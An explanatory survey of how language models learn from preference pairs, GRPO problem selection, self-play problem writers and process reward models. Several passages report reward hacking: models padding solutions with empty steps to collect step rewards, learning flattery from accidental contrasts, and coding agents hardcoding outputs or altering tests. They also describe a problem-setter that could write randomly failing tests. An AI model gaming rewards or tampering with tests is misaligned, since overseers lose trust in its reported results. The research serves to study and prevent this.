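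This works because most of the difference lies in the right direction. If the teachers' errors reinforced the learner's own, training could make the learner worse. Geng and colleagues prove that this is rare when the models have many parameters. At least 90% of teacher pairs improve the learner when the learner is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

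The pattern is less regular in language models. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, gains grew with the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers until that difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The two combinations that did harm paired preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. During training, Tülu's probability of writing either answer fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the learner's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

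### Comparisons and demonstrations

A demonstration shows the learner what to do, while a comparison only ranks two attempts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much information each gives a learner trying to infer a reward in a small grid. It measures this by the share of possible rewards still consistent with the feedback.

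With 1 to 20 pieces of randomly chosen feedback, demonstrations always left fewer possibilities than comparisons, though the gap nearly closed at 15 to 20. An expert's route shows at every step that the chosen move is at least as good as each alternative, whereas a comparison supplies a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave fewer possibilities because they can also rank two bad routes, which an expert never demonstrates.

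This result assumes a flawless expert, and Tülu's teachers were far from that. This is why comparing their answers helped where imitating them would not have. In Geng and colleagues' tests, DPO on preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model brought a larger gain than imitating the 72-billion-parameter one. But Tülu had already learned from strong demonstrations, so it may have had little to gain from more demonstrations.

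Random comparisons can also waste effort. In a second set of grids, where the main danger was lava, two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it, so many comparisons gave no information about avoiding lava.

### A pair teaches every difference

Contrast also opens a route to gaming. Suppose a reward model adds up features $\phi$ of an answer, each multiplied by a learned weight $w$. One training step on a pair changes the weights in proportion to

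$$\Delta w\ \propto\ \big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big)$$

In a comparison, features that both answers have cancel out, and every feature that differs gets some of the credit. Suppose two answers to 5 + 2 × 3 are compared. The preferred one is right and opens with "Great question!", while the rejected one is wrong and has no greeting. If correctness and flattery both start with a weight of zero, each gains 0.5. The learner can then get as much reward by adding the greeting to a wrong answer as by correcting the arithmetic. If an annotator marks the preference as strong and the loss includes a margin of 1, each gains 0.73, so the margin also increases the unintended reward for flattery.

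Geng and colleagues showed how much a model can learn from such a contrast by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold section headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

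None of the preferred answers in the model's training data had more than three headings, yet the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add more headings without learning a limit.

A judge's bias toward long answers passes to the model trained on its labels in the same way. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best weak pairs, and it agreed with the model-size rule 80.5% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and scored lower. Its average over all 11 benchmarks showed little of this problem, at 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the model-size labels.

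Training on pairs can also transfer differences in safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model at most tasks but easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into ignoring its safety training. After DPO on pairs from these two models, Tülu's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The standard Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, and the Llama pairs lowered it to 82.0, even though their preferred model was the more resistant one. The difference in safety between the Qwen models therefore explains at most part of the fall. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these data sets share, also played a role.

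### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair has two answers that match in everything except the quality the developer wants to teach. For the sum, both answers could have the same greeting, layout and length, and differ only in whether they multiply first. The comparison then neither rewards nor penalizes the greeting. The last row of the headings table gives a little evidence for this remedy, since pairs matched on headings left the model's use of headings almost unchanged.

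Human editors can produce something close to a minimal pair. For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators improved the preferred answer by hand, and the edited version was ranked above the preferred answer, which was ranked above the rejected one. An edited answer keeps much of the original wording, but adding missing facts also makes it longer.

Pairs can also be too similar. People and reward models are unreliable when two answers are close in quality, and Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers when training Llama 3's reward model. Geng and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn less from pairs with a small difference in quality. A good minimal pair therefore has a large difference in the intended quality, such as 11 against 21, and as little difference as possible in everything else.

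Counterfactual augmentation keeps the original pair and adds altered copies that break the accidental link. For the sum, the developer would add a pair in which the wrong answer has the greeting and the right one doesn't. If correctness and flattery both start at 0, the original pair adds 0.5 to each. The new pair adds another 0.5 to correctness and subtracts 0.5 from flattery, leaving correctness at 1 and flattery at 0.

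More pairs of the original kind wouldn't achieve this. If every right answer also has the greeting, rewarding the greeting fits the data as well as rewarding correctness does. Larian and colleagues prove a similar result for their grids: even unlimited feedback from one layout can't determine the reward if some relevant difference never occurs there. When their teacher chose layouts and feedback to cover the missing differences, the learner used the comparisons to behave perfectly or nearly perfectly on ten new layouts. With the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, it still made serious mistakes.

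That teacher knew the true reward and could list every relevant difference. A developer working with text has to guess which accidental features matter, and a pair balanced for greetings and length may still differ in tone or confidence. If another model rewrites the answers, its writing habits can introduce a new difference between the rewrites and the originals. Randomly assigning rewrites to preferred and rejected answers would keep those habits from consistently indicating which answer is better.

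## Choosing problems the learner sometimes solves

If a learner solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others, its own answers provide a contrast between success and failure. GRPO depends on that contrast because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group pass or all fail. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such groups silent.

### How much eight marks can teach

Suppose the learner solves a problem with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent. All $G$ answers pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

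$$U(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The reward $R$ for each answer is 1 or 0. Squaring it changes nothing, so $R$ and $R^2$ both average $p$, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The strength of the push towards correct answers is also $p(1-p)$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because correct answers make up a share $p$ of the samples and each has an advantage of $1-p$.

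A pass-or-fail mark also answers a yes-or-no question, so its expected information, or entropy, $H(R)$, follows the same formula as for a learner's questions in machine teaching, with $p$ as the chance of a "yes".

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Variance of the reward | Bits in eight marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.16 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.09 | 3.8 |
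| 0.01 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.6 |

A problem that the learner solves 99% of the time has the same figures as one it solves 1% of the time.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use this count to explain how small a useful update can be. With $k$ answers per problem, the rewards carry $k\cdot H(R)$ bits, which is at most $k$. The answers are far longer, but without the rewards they contain nothing that would improve the learner. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 school maths problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on new problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. One explanation they offer is that the model already contained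 the mathematical knowledge and only its style had to change, for example by writing longer answers.

The bit count is an upper limit on the information GRPO can use. Eight failed attempts at a problem with a 10% success rate carry 1.2 bits, but that information is about how hard the problem is, and GRPO discards it when it subtracts the group's average reward.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

Silent groups become more common as training succeeds, because the learner gets more problems right every time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, saw the share of fully solved problems rise throughout a run. Each batch then held fewer useful problems, which made the gradient smaller and noisier. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, adds a filter to each training step:

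1. Draw a batch of problems, sample 16 answers to each and check them.
2. Discard every problem whose answers all passed or all failed, and put the rest in a buffer.
3. If the buffer doesn't yet hold a full batch, draw more problems.
4. Update the learner on the buffer.

Yu and colleagues tested their filter, dynamic sampling, on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, using problems from the AIME 2024 competition. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes, which dealt with overlong answers, rare tokens and the weighting of long answers, raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, but they added the changes one after another, so it reflects the filter's effect on top of the other four. The test also has only 30 problems, so eight points is a difference of two or three problems.

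If only half the groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, dynamic sampling needs 1,024 problems and 16,384 answers to fill a batch of 512 problems, and it discards half of those answers. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, since their system had to wait for the longest answers anyway and the learner needed fewer updates. However, *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) found that dynamic sampling generated substantially more answers than methods that predict difficulty. In an ablation with groups of eight, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it used more compute without improving accuracy.

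*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a fixed group size discards most hard problems and narrows training to those of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 answers contain both correct and incorrect ones. Filtering out the other 85% leaves this bias unchanged, because plain GRPO learns nothing from those groups either. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers per problem. At the same success rate, a group of 64 answers has a 47% chance of being mixed.

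Another option is to make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the learner the first part of a worked solution and adjusts the length of that part until the learner succeeds at a chosen rate. On its set of hard problems, a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Providing partial solutions made a substantial share of the unsolved training problems learnable.

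### Predicting difficulty before sampling

A trainer can avoid most of the waste by estimating $p$, the learner's chance of solving a problem, before the learner writes anything. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) uses the learner's past results to give each problem a priority of $p(1-p)$. With eight attempts per problem, untried problems can start at 0.2, which places them after problems with three to five correct answers (at least 0.23) and before those with two (0.19).

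*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over each problem's success rate, updates it after every attempt and picks problems predicted to be near 0.5. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models* trains a small separate model to make the prediction, and did consistently better than choosing problems at random. Graded rewards have no natural target like 0.5, so it predicts their variance instead. *ThinkPrior* estimates the difficulty of problems the learner has never tried.

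Estimates of how often the learner solves a problem go out of date during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school maths problems through a GRPO run. At the start, the learner solved 270 of them between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time. Only 56 of those were still in that range at the end, although the overall ranking from easy to hard had changed little.

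### Easy examples first, and the 85% rule

Ordering examples by difficulty is a much older practice than GRPO. Bengio and colleagues formalised it as curriculum learning in 2009, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). A curriculum usually moves from easy examples to hard ones.

Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, calculated the best difficulty for a learner that makes two-way choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let $\Delta$ be the strength of the evidence and $\beta$ the learner's precision, which training improves. With bell-shaped noise, the learner's accuracy is $\Phi(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\phi$ its density. The gain in accuracy per unit of precision is

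$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\Phi(\beta\Delta)=\Delta\,\phi(\beta\Delta)$$

This is largest at $\beta\Delta=1$, where accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. Other kinds of noise move the optimum, to 75% in one case.

In Wilson and colleagues' theory, the optimum is above 50% because guessing gets 50% on a two-way choice. A learner scores that low only when $\Delta$ is zero and there is no evidence to learn from. On a maths problem with an open answer, guessing almost never works, so a 50% success rate means the learner has partly learned to solve it. The learner in the theory also finds out the right answer on every trial, so it can learn from a single attempt, whereas GRPO needs a success and a failure to compare.

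### Does the choice of problems improve the learner?

The learner can learn from mixed groups, but it may not get better at new problems as a result. Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with three runs of each.

| Choice of training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| All problems (plain GRPO) | 64.4% |
| Always those solved 37.5–62.5% of the time | 64.5% |
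| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Easy to hard in stages, ending with those solved 25–50% of the time | 65.9% |
| The same, then 100 updates on those solved 12.5–37.5% of the time | 64.1% |

Training only on the problems with the most mixed groups did no better than training on all the problems. The staged curriculum beat the other methods in all three runs, even though Li and colleagues judged each of those methods by its best test score at any point in training. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret because the learner had also trained for longer by then. All the differences are small, and they come from one small model on one set of problems.

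In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from curricula. They generated arithmetic and logic puzzles of precisely set difficulty, for instance by number of inference steps, then trained models on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Every schedule used the same number of updates. On arithmetic puzzles with at least 11 steps, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after an easy-to-hard curriculum. Llama-3.2-3B scored 44%, 87% and 87%. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order did worse overall than uniform mixing.

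Mordig and colleagues based their schedules on the structure of the puzzles, not on the learner's performance, so their results don't test selection by success rate. They also compared only final accuracy, so a curriculum may still speed up learning. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a curriculum that responded to the learner did help. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began a word task with three-letter words and got longer ones whenever its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a copy that saw all lengths from the start and ended up better even on the longest words. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) gives two conditions that might reconcile such results. One is that a curriculum adds little when the learner already earns rewards on most problems.

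### Flawed problems look informative

Selecting problems with mixed results picks up those with faulty answer keys as well as those at the edge of the learner's ability. Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems. The learner solves 900 of them 99% of the time and another 50 half the time. The last 50 have two valid answers, but the key accepts only one, so the learner also passes those half the time. If the learner attempts each problem eight times, these ambiguous problems make up 5% of the pool but about 29% of the problems with both passes and failures. That share grows as the learner masters the sound problems, because it can master the ambiguous ones only by memorising which answer the key accepts.

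A wrong answer key does more direct damage. If the key gives 21 as the answer to 5 + 2 × 3, a good learner might write 11 seven times and 21 once by mistake. The mistake gets an advantage of 2.65 and each right answer gets −0.38. *Max Out GRPO Signal* points out that the advantage of an answer marked correct grows as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers marked correct, so the rarest accidental matches are reinforced most strongly. The filter does remove a problem if no answer matches its wrong key.

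True-or-false questions have a similar problem. A learner that guesses passes half of them, which gives the highest possible variance and eight full bits per group, but those bits are all noise. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. Requiring answers that are hard to guess reduces this risk. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite competition problems so that every answer is a whole number, mainly to keep the checker from misreading formulas. For example, an answer of $11-2\sqrt6$ became $11+2+6=19$.

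Ambiguous problems can also reward cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from a common benchmark and identified nine as ambiguous. In some of these, the tests accepted only one arbitrary choice among several valid outputs, so an agent could pass only by hardcoding that output or altering the tests. Agents cheated far more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others. *EvilGenie* only evaluated finished agents, but in training, a group with seven honest failures and one successful cheat would count as mixed, and the filter would keep it.

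### Models that write their own problems

A learner eventually outgrows a fixed set of problems, so some developers train a model to write new ones at the right difficulty. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails. With $n$ attempts per puzzle, its expected reward is

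$$1-p-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at a success rate of about 0.26. A harder puzzle would bring a larger reward if solved, but the solver is too likely to fail all eight attempts. Running every program in Python produces the correct answer and confirms that the puzzle works.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried this on maths questions, which have no program to run. A challenger writes a question, and a separate solver answers it ten times. The solver's most common answer serves as the key. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match it, the challenger earns

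$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on a set of maths tests. Without the repetition penalty it reached 45.8, and without the filter 47.4.

This reward favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, whatever the cause. A vague question with two readings can receive the maximum reward and also pass the filter. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that the score captures only how confused the solver is. Huang and colleagues checked the answer keys against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The challenger had made its questions harder, and the solver's majority vote had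 become less reliable. The maths score fell to 46.5 in a fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

Running code verifies the answers, but a problem-setter can still exploit the difficulty target. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to plant bugs in real software and repair them, with a similar reward. They point out that the bug-planter could write a test that fails at random, at exactly the rate that maximizes its reward. If the rules banned random tests, it could hide a random fault in code too tangled for the solver to understand. A setter with less freedom could hold the solver at the target rate by making one kind of problem longer and longer, such as by adding digits to multiplication problems. In each case, the setter gets its maximum reward while the solver stops learning anything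 useful.

These strategies are theoretical, and a model might not find them. Wei and colleagues did observe that a simple prompt produced superficial one-line bugs, which taught the solver little. They got better bugs by telling the model to remove whole sections of code or undo past changes. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass before the bug is added and fail afterward, and that every altered file contributes to the failure. With these measures, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and did better than a model trained on bug reports written or selected by people. Wei and colleagues still advise against training the setter long enough to perfect its strategy.

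Other self-play systems have needed similar repairs. The question-writer in *SPELL* (2025) kept generating trivial variations of the same question until the developers gave it a record of recent questions. The model that judged answers drifted when it trained on its own majority vote, so the developers kept its judgments consistent with fixed rules on questions those rules could grade. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

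A more direct remedy is to reward the problem-writer for how much the student improves, rather than for uncertainty. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measuring improvement on real problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. The problem-writer would get no reward for a randomly failing test, because practising on it wouldn't help the student with anything else. This reward is close to Devidze and colleagues' definition of informativeness, the learner's true performance after an update, but each measurement requires training the student.

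## Scoring the steps of a solution

An outcome reward gives every step of an answer the same credit. A process reward model scores each step separately, so training can penalise a mistake without penalising the correct steps around it. The reward model learns from labelled steps, so the meaning of a high score depends on how developers labelled them.

### Labels from people

The best-known human labels come from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems and mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also had to bring the solution closer. Any other step was negative, and labelling normally stopped at the first negative step. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

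Human labels are expensive, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions. The researchers retrained the reward model between rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, choosing solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

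Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to pick among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was right. When the reward model picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent maths, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions per question, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

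### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with a sampling procedure. A second model, the completer, takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it $N$ times. A checker then compares the final answers with the key, and the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of right completions}}{N},\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one completion is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

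Suppose that after "5 + 2 = 7" the completer reaches 21 in seven of eight attempts, and in the eighth it corrects the mistake and reaches 11. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1. If a completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, eight attempts will give that mistake a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues still used hard labels, with eight completions, because hard labels fit into an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

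The step scores were still useful as rewards. Training on them with PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

Sampled labels measure how likely the completer is to reach a correct answer from the current position, not whether the latest step is true. They can overrate a mistake that the completer often repairs and underrate a sound step towards a method it can't carry out.

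### Labels from AI judges and proof checkers

An AI judge can read a step and label it directly. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search tool, an AI judge's step labels agreed with the researchers' own 84% of the time. The paper also compared the judge with a frontier model, measuring agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The two models agreed well on final answers (0.82) but hardly at all on reasoning steps (0.12), where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

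Labels from formal proof checkers still depend on how each step is translated into code and on what counts as an error, though they seem to leave less room for opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a proof with a line of code for the proof checker Lean and labels the step by whether Lean accepts the line. In one of its examples, a step correctly uses a fact about divisibility but is labeled wrong because the Lean version names the theorem in a form that the library doesn't accept. The labels also mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench, a common test of error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* tentatively attributes most of its model's shortfall on that test to this difference.

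*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using learned scorers to grade steps brings back the reward gaming that checking answers had removed. It proposes testing steps with fixed programmatic rules instead. These rules can show that a step is valid, but a valid step may still be useless.

### Correct steps that go nowhere

Suppose a solution begins with "We need to work out 5 + 2 × 3" and then repeats that sentence as its second step. Both steps are correct, so a reward for correctness gives credit for both, although neither brings the learner closer to the answer, 11.

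Whether neutral steps count as good or bad barely affects the choice between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues' reward model got 78.2% when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they counted them as bad. But nobody had trained the model that wrote those solutions to score well on the reward model. An early phase of the labelling suggests what could go wrong with such training. In that phase, people labelled several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

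Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw the problem in training. They rewarded Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for a correct final answer and added the sum of its step scores, which came from a reward model trained on sampled completions. With the answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

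The learner had found that more steps brought more reward. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later included steps that were a single word or an emoji. Even a step that scored 0.12 added to the total, which reached 146. A right answer added only 5, so the answer reward had almost no influence.

### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance with a second model, which they call the prover. Let $s$ be the question and the steps so far, and $a$ the next step. The reward is

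$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly before the step and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance afterwards. This is the advantage of the step, calculated for the prover instead of the learner. If a step raises the prover's chance from 0.30 to 0.70, it earns 0.40. If the learner then restates the question, the chance stays at 0.70 and the step earns 0. A mistake that cuts the chance from 0.70 to 0.20 costs 0.50.

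If the reward were the chance itself instead of the change, the restatement would receive a reward of 0.70. Setlur and colleagues tried this, and across several runs the learner began every solution with the heading "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". It then often wrote one long sentence and went straight to an answer. When asked for $x^2+y^2-z^2+2xy$ with $x=-3$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$, it wrote that one only had to plug in the values and simplify, then answered −2 instead of the correct −12.

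A step can be scored by the chance of reaching a correct answer after it, or by how much it changes that chance. With exact rewards for every possible next step, the two schemes would lead to the same update, because the chance before the step is the same for every option. In practice the learner samples only a few steps, and subtracting the earlier chance keeps it from reinforcing a step just because the solution so far was already good.

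The learner trains on this progress reward together with the outcome. In the policy gradient, step $a$ has the weight

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the learner's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets how much the prover's opinion counts. Using the learner as its own prover would add nothing, because the policy gradient already reinforces steps according to the learner's own advantage.

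### A prover that sometimes fails

A stronger prover is not necessarily a better one. If the prover can solve the problem from any position, its chance of success is close to 1 before and after every step, so even a bad mistake goes unpenalized. A brilliant step likewise gets no credit from a prover that never succeeds, because its chance is always 0.

One way to get a prover of adjustable strength is to let the learner itself make $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the learner's own chance after a step is $Q^\pi$, this prover's chance is

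$$Q^\mu=1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$$

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between such provers' success rates after a good step and after a bad one. The weak learner finishes correctly 20% of the time after the good step and 5% after the bad one. For the strong learner, the rates are 90% and 60%.

| Prover | Gap for the weak learner | Gap for the strong learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 attempt (the learner itself) | 15 | 30 |
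| Best of 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Best of 32 | 19 | 0 |
| Best of 128 | less than 1 | 0 |

Allowing four attempts nearly triples the contrast for the weak learner and almost removes it for the strong one. As with reward models, no prover is best for every learner.

For an idealised learner, Setlur and colleagues derive a lower limit on the improvement from one small update. Leaving out constants and setting $\alpha$ to 1, it is

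$$\text{improvement}\ \gtrsim\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The first term measures how much the learner's possible next steps differ in value for the prover. It resembles reward variance, but compares steps from the same position instead of whole answers. The second term is positive when the same steps help both the prover and the learner, and negative when a step that helps one hinders the other. A good prover therefore needs to distinguish between the learner's steps, and the steps that help it can't differ too much from those that help the learner. This condition does not require the prover to be stronger than the learner.

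In a toy task, the learner had to write a hidden sequence of numbers and earned the outcome reward only for the complete sequence. With a suitable prover, the learner reached perfect accuracy in 350 updates, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Much weaker or stronger provers didn't help.

### Search and training results

Setlur and colleagues trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict the prover's progress, which avoids running the prover at every step. They tested these verifiers on MATH with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

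In the first test, the verifiers guided a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. The search was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and it used compute 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. Part of the advantage came from searching step by step. When the 9-billion-parameter model's verifier only ranked complete solutions, it was about 4% more accurate than the outcome reward model.

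The best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 in a search with the smallest model. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself as prover, which the theory allows.

In reinforcement learning, the progress rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter learner and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter learner. Both ended more than 7% ahead of copies trained with an outcome reward model, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training. The smallest model was the best prover for both learners. The learners overtook their provers within a few updates, yet the fixed verifiers remained useful. When both training and search used the verifiers, the learners also solved some problems within 32 attempts that their starting model hadn't solved in 256.

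### What exact differences guarantee

Exact progress rewards can't be collected by writing more steps. They are potential-based bonuses, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, so the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_H,a_H)-V^\mu(s_1)$$

After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so $Q^\mu(s_H,a_H)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 0.30. The first step of a solution raises it to 0.70, the second restates the question, and the third gives the right answer. These steps score 0.40, 0 and 0.30, for a total of 0.70. If the third step gives a wrong answer instead, it scores −0.70 and the total is −0.30. Adding more restatements would not change either total, because each one scores 0.

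If training credits each step with all the progress rewards that follow it, this guarantee holds, but the average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues instead credit a step only with its own progress, which gives the learner new information, but shaping is then no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Suppose a step raises the prover's chance of success by 0.40 but lowers the learner's by 0.20, perhaps because it begins a method that only the prover can carry out. With $\alpha=1$, the step has a net reward of 0.20 and training reinforces it, but with $\alpha=0.25$ its net reward is $-0.10$.

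Learned estimates weaken the guarantee further. With eight completions sampled before an idle step and eight after it, the measured change is typically off by about 0.25 when the chance of success is one half. A trained verifier averages out much of this noise, but if it predicts each step's progress separately, its predictions need not cancel. An error of 0.02 in favour of each idle step would make a hundred of them worth 2 points, twice the value of a right answer. If progress is instead the difference between one model's scores before and after each step, the intermediate scores cancel, but the total then depends on the score of the last step. Unless a checker supplies that score, the learner can gain by ending on a step that only looks promising.

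Gao and colleagues used differences of this kind to repair their own reward. Their Delta method rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, which is the reverse of a progress reward. The last step gets no such reward, only the one from the answer check. When training adds up the Delta rewards from a given step onwards, the later scores cancel and leave only that step's score. The total for a whole solution is therefore the score of its first step, which is at most 1 however many steps follow.

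A second method, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero. Most steps then score zero, and only poor steps are penalized. Together, the two methods prevented the collapse. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reached 31.4%, compared with 11.2% with raw step scores, but this was less than a point above the 30.6% it reached with the answer reward alone.

### Summing scores or taking the minimum

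People who use process reward models to rank solutions often score a solution by its worst step, while reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for each step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace much of the gaming of the reward to this mismatch.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sound steps and a right answer | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
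| Three sound steps, then a mistake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| The question restated ten times | 0.95 each | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| The question restated once | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding up the step scores favours long solutions, even wrong ones. Using the lowest step score instead removes the reward for length and penalises the mistake, but a solution that only restates the problem still scores higher than the right one.

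Their method, PURE, builds the minimum into training. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the worst step, the value credited to step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

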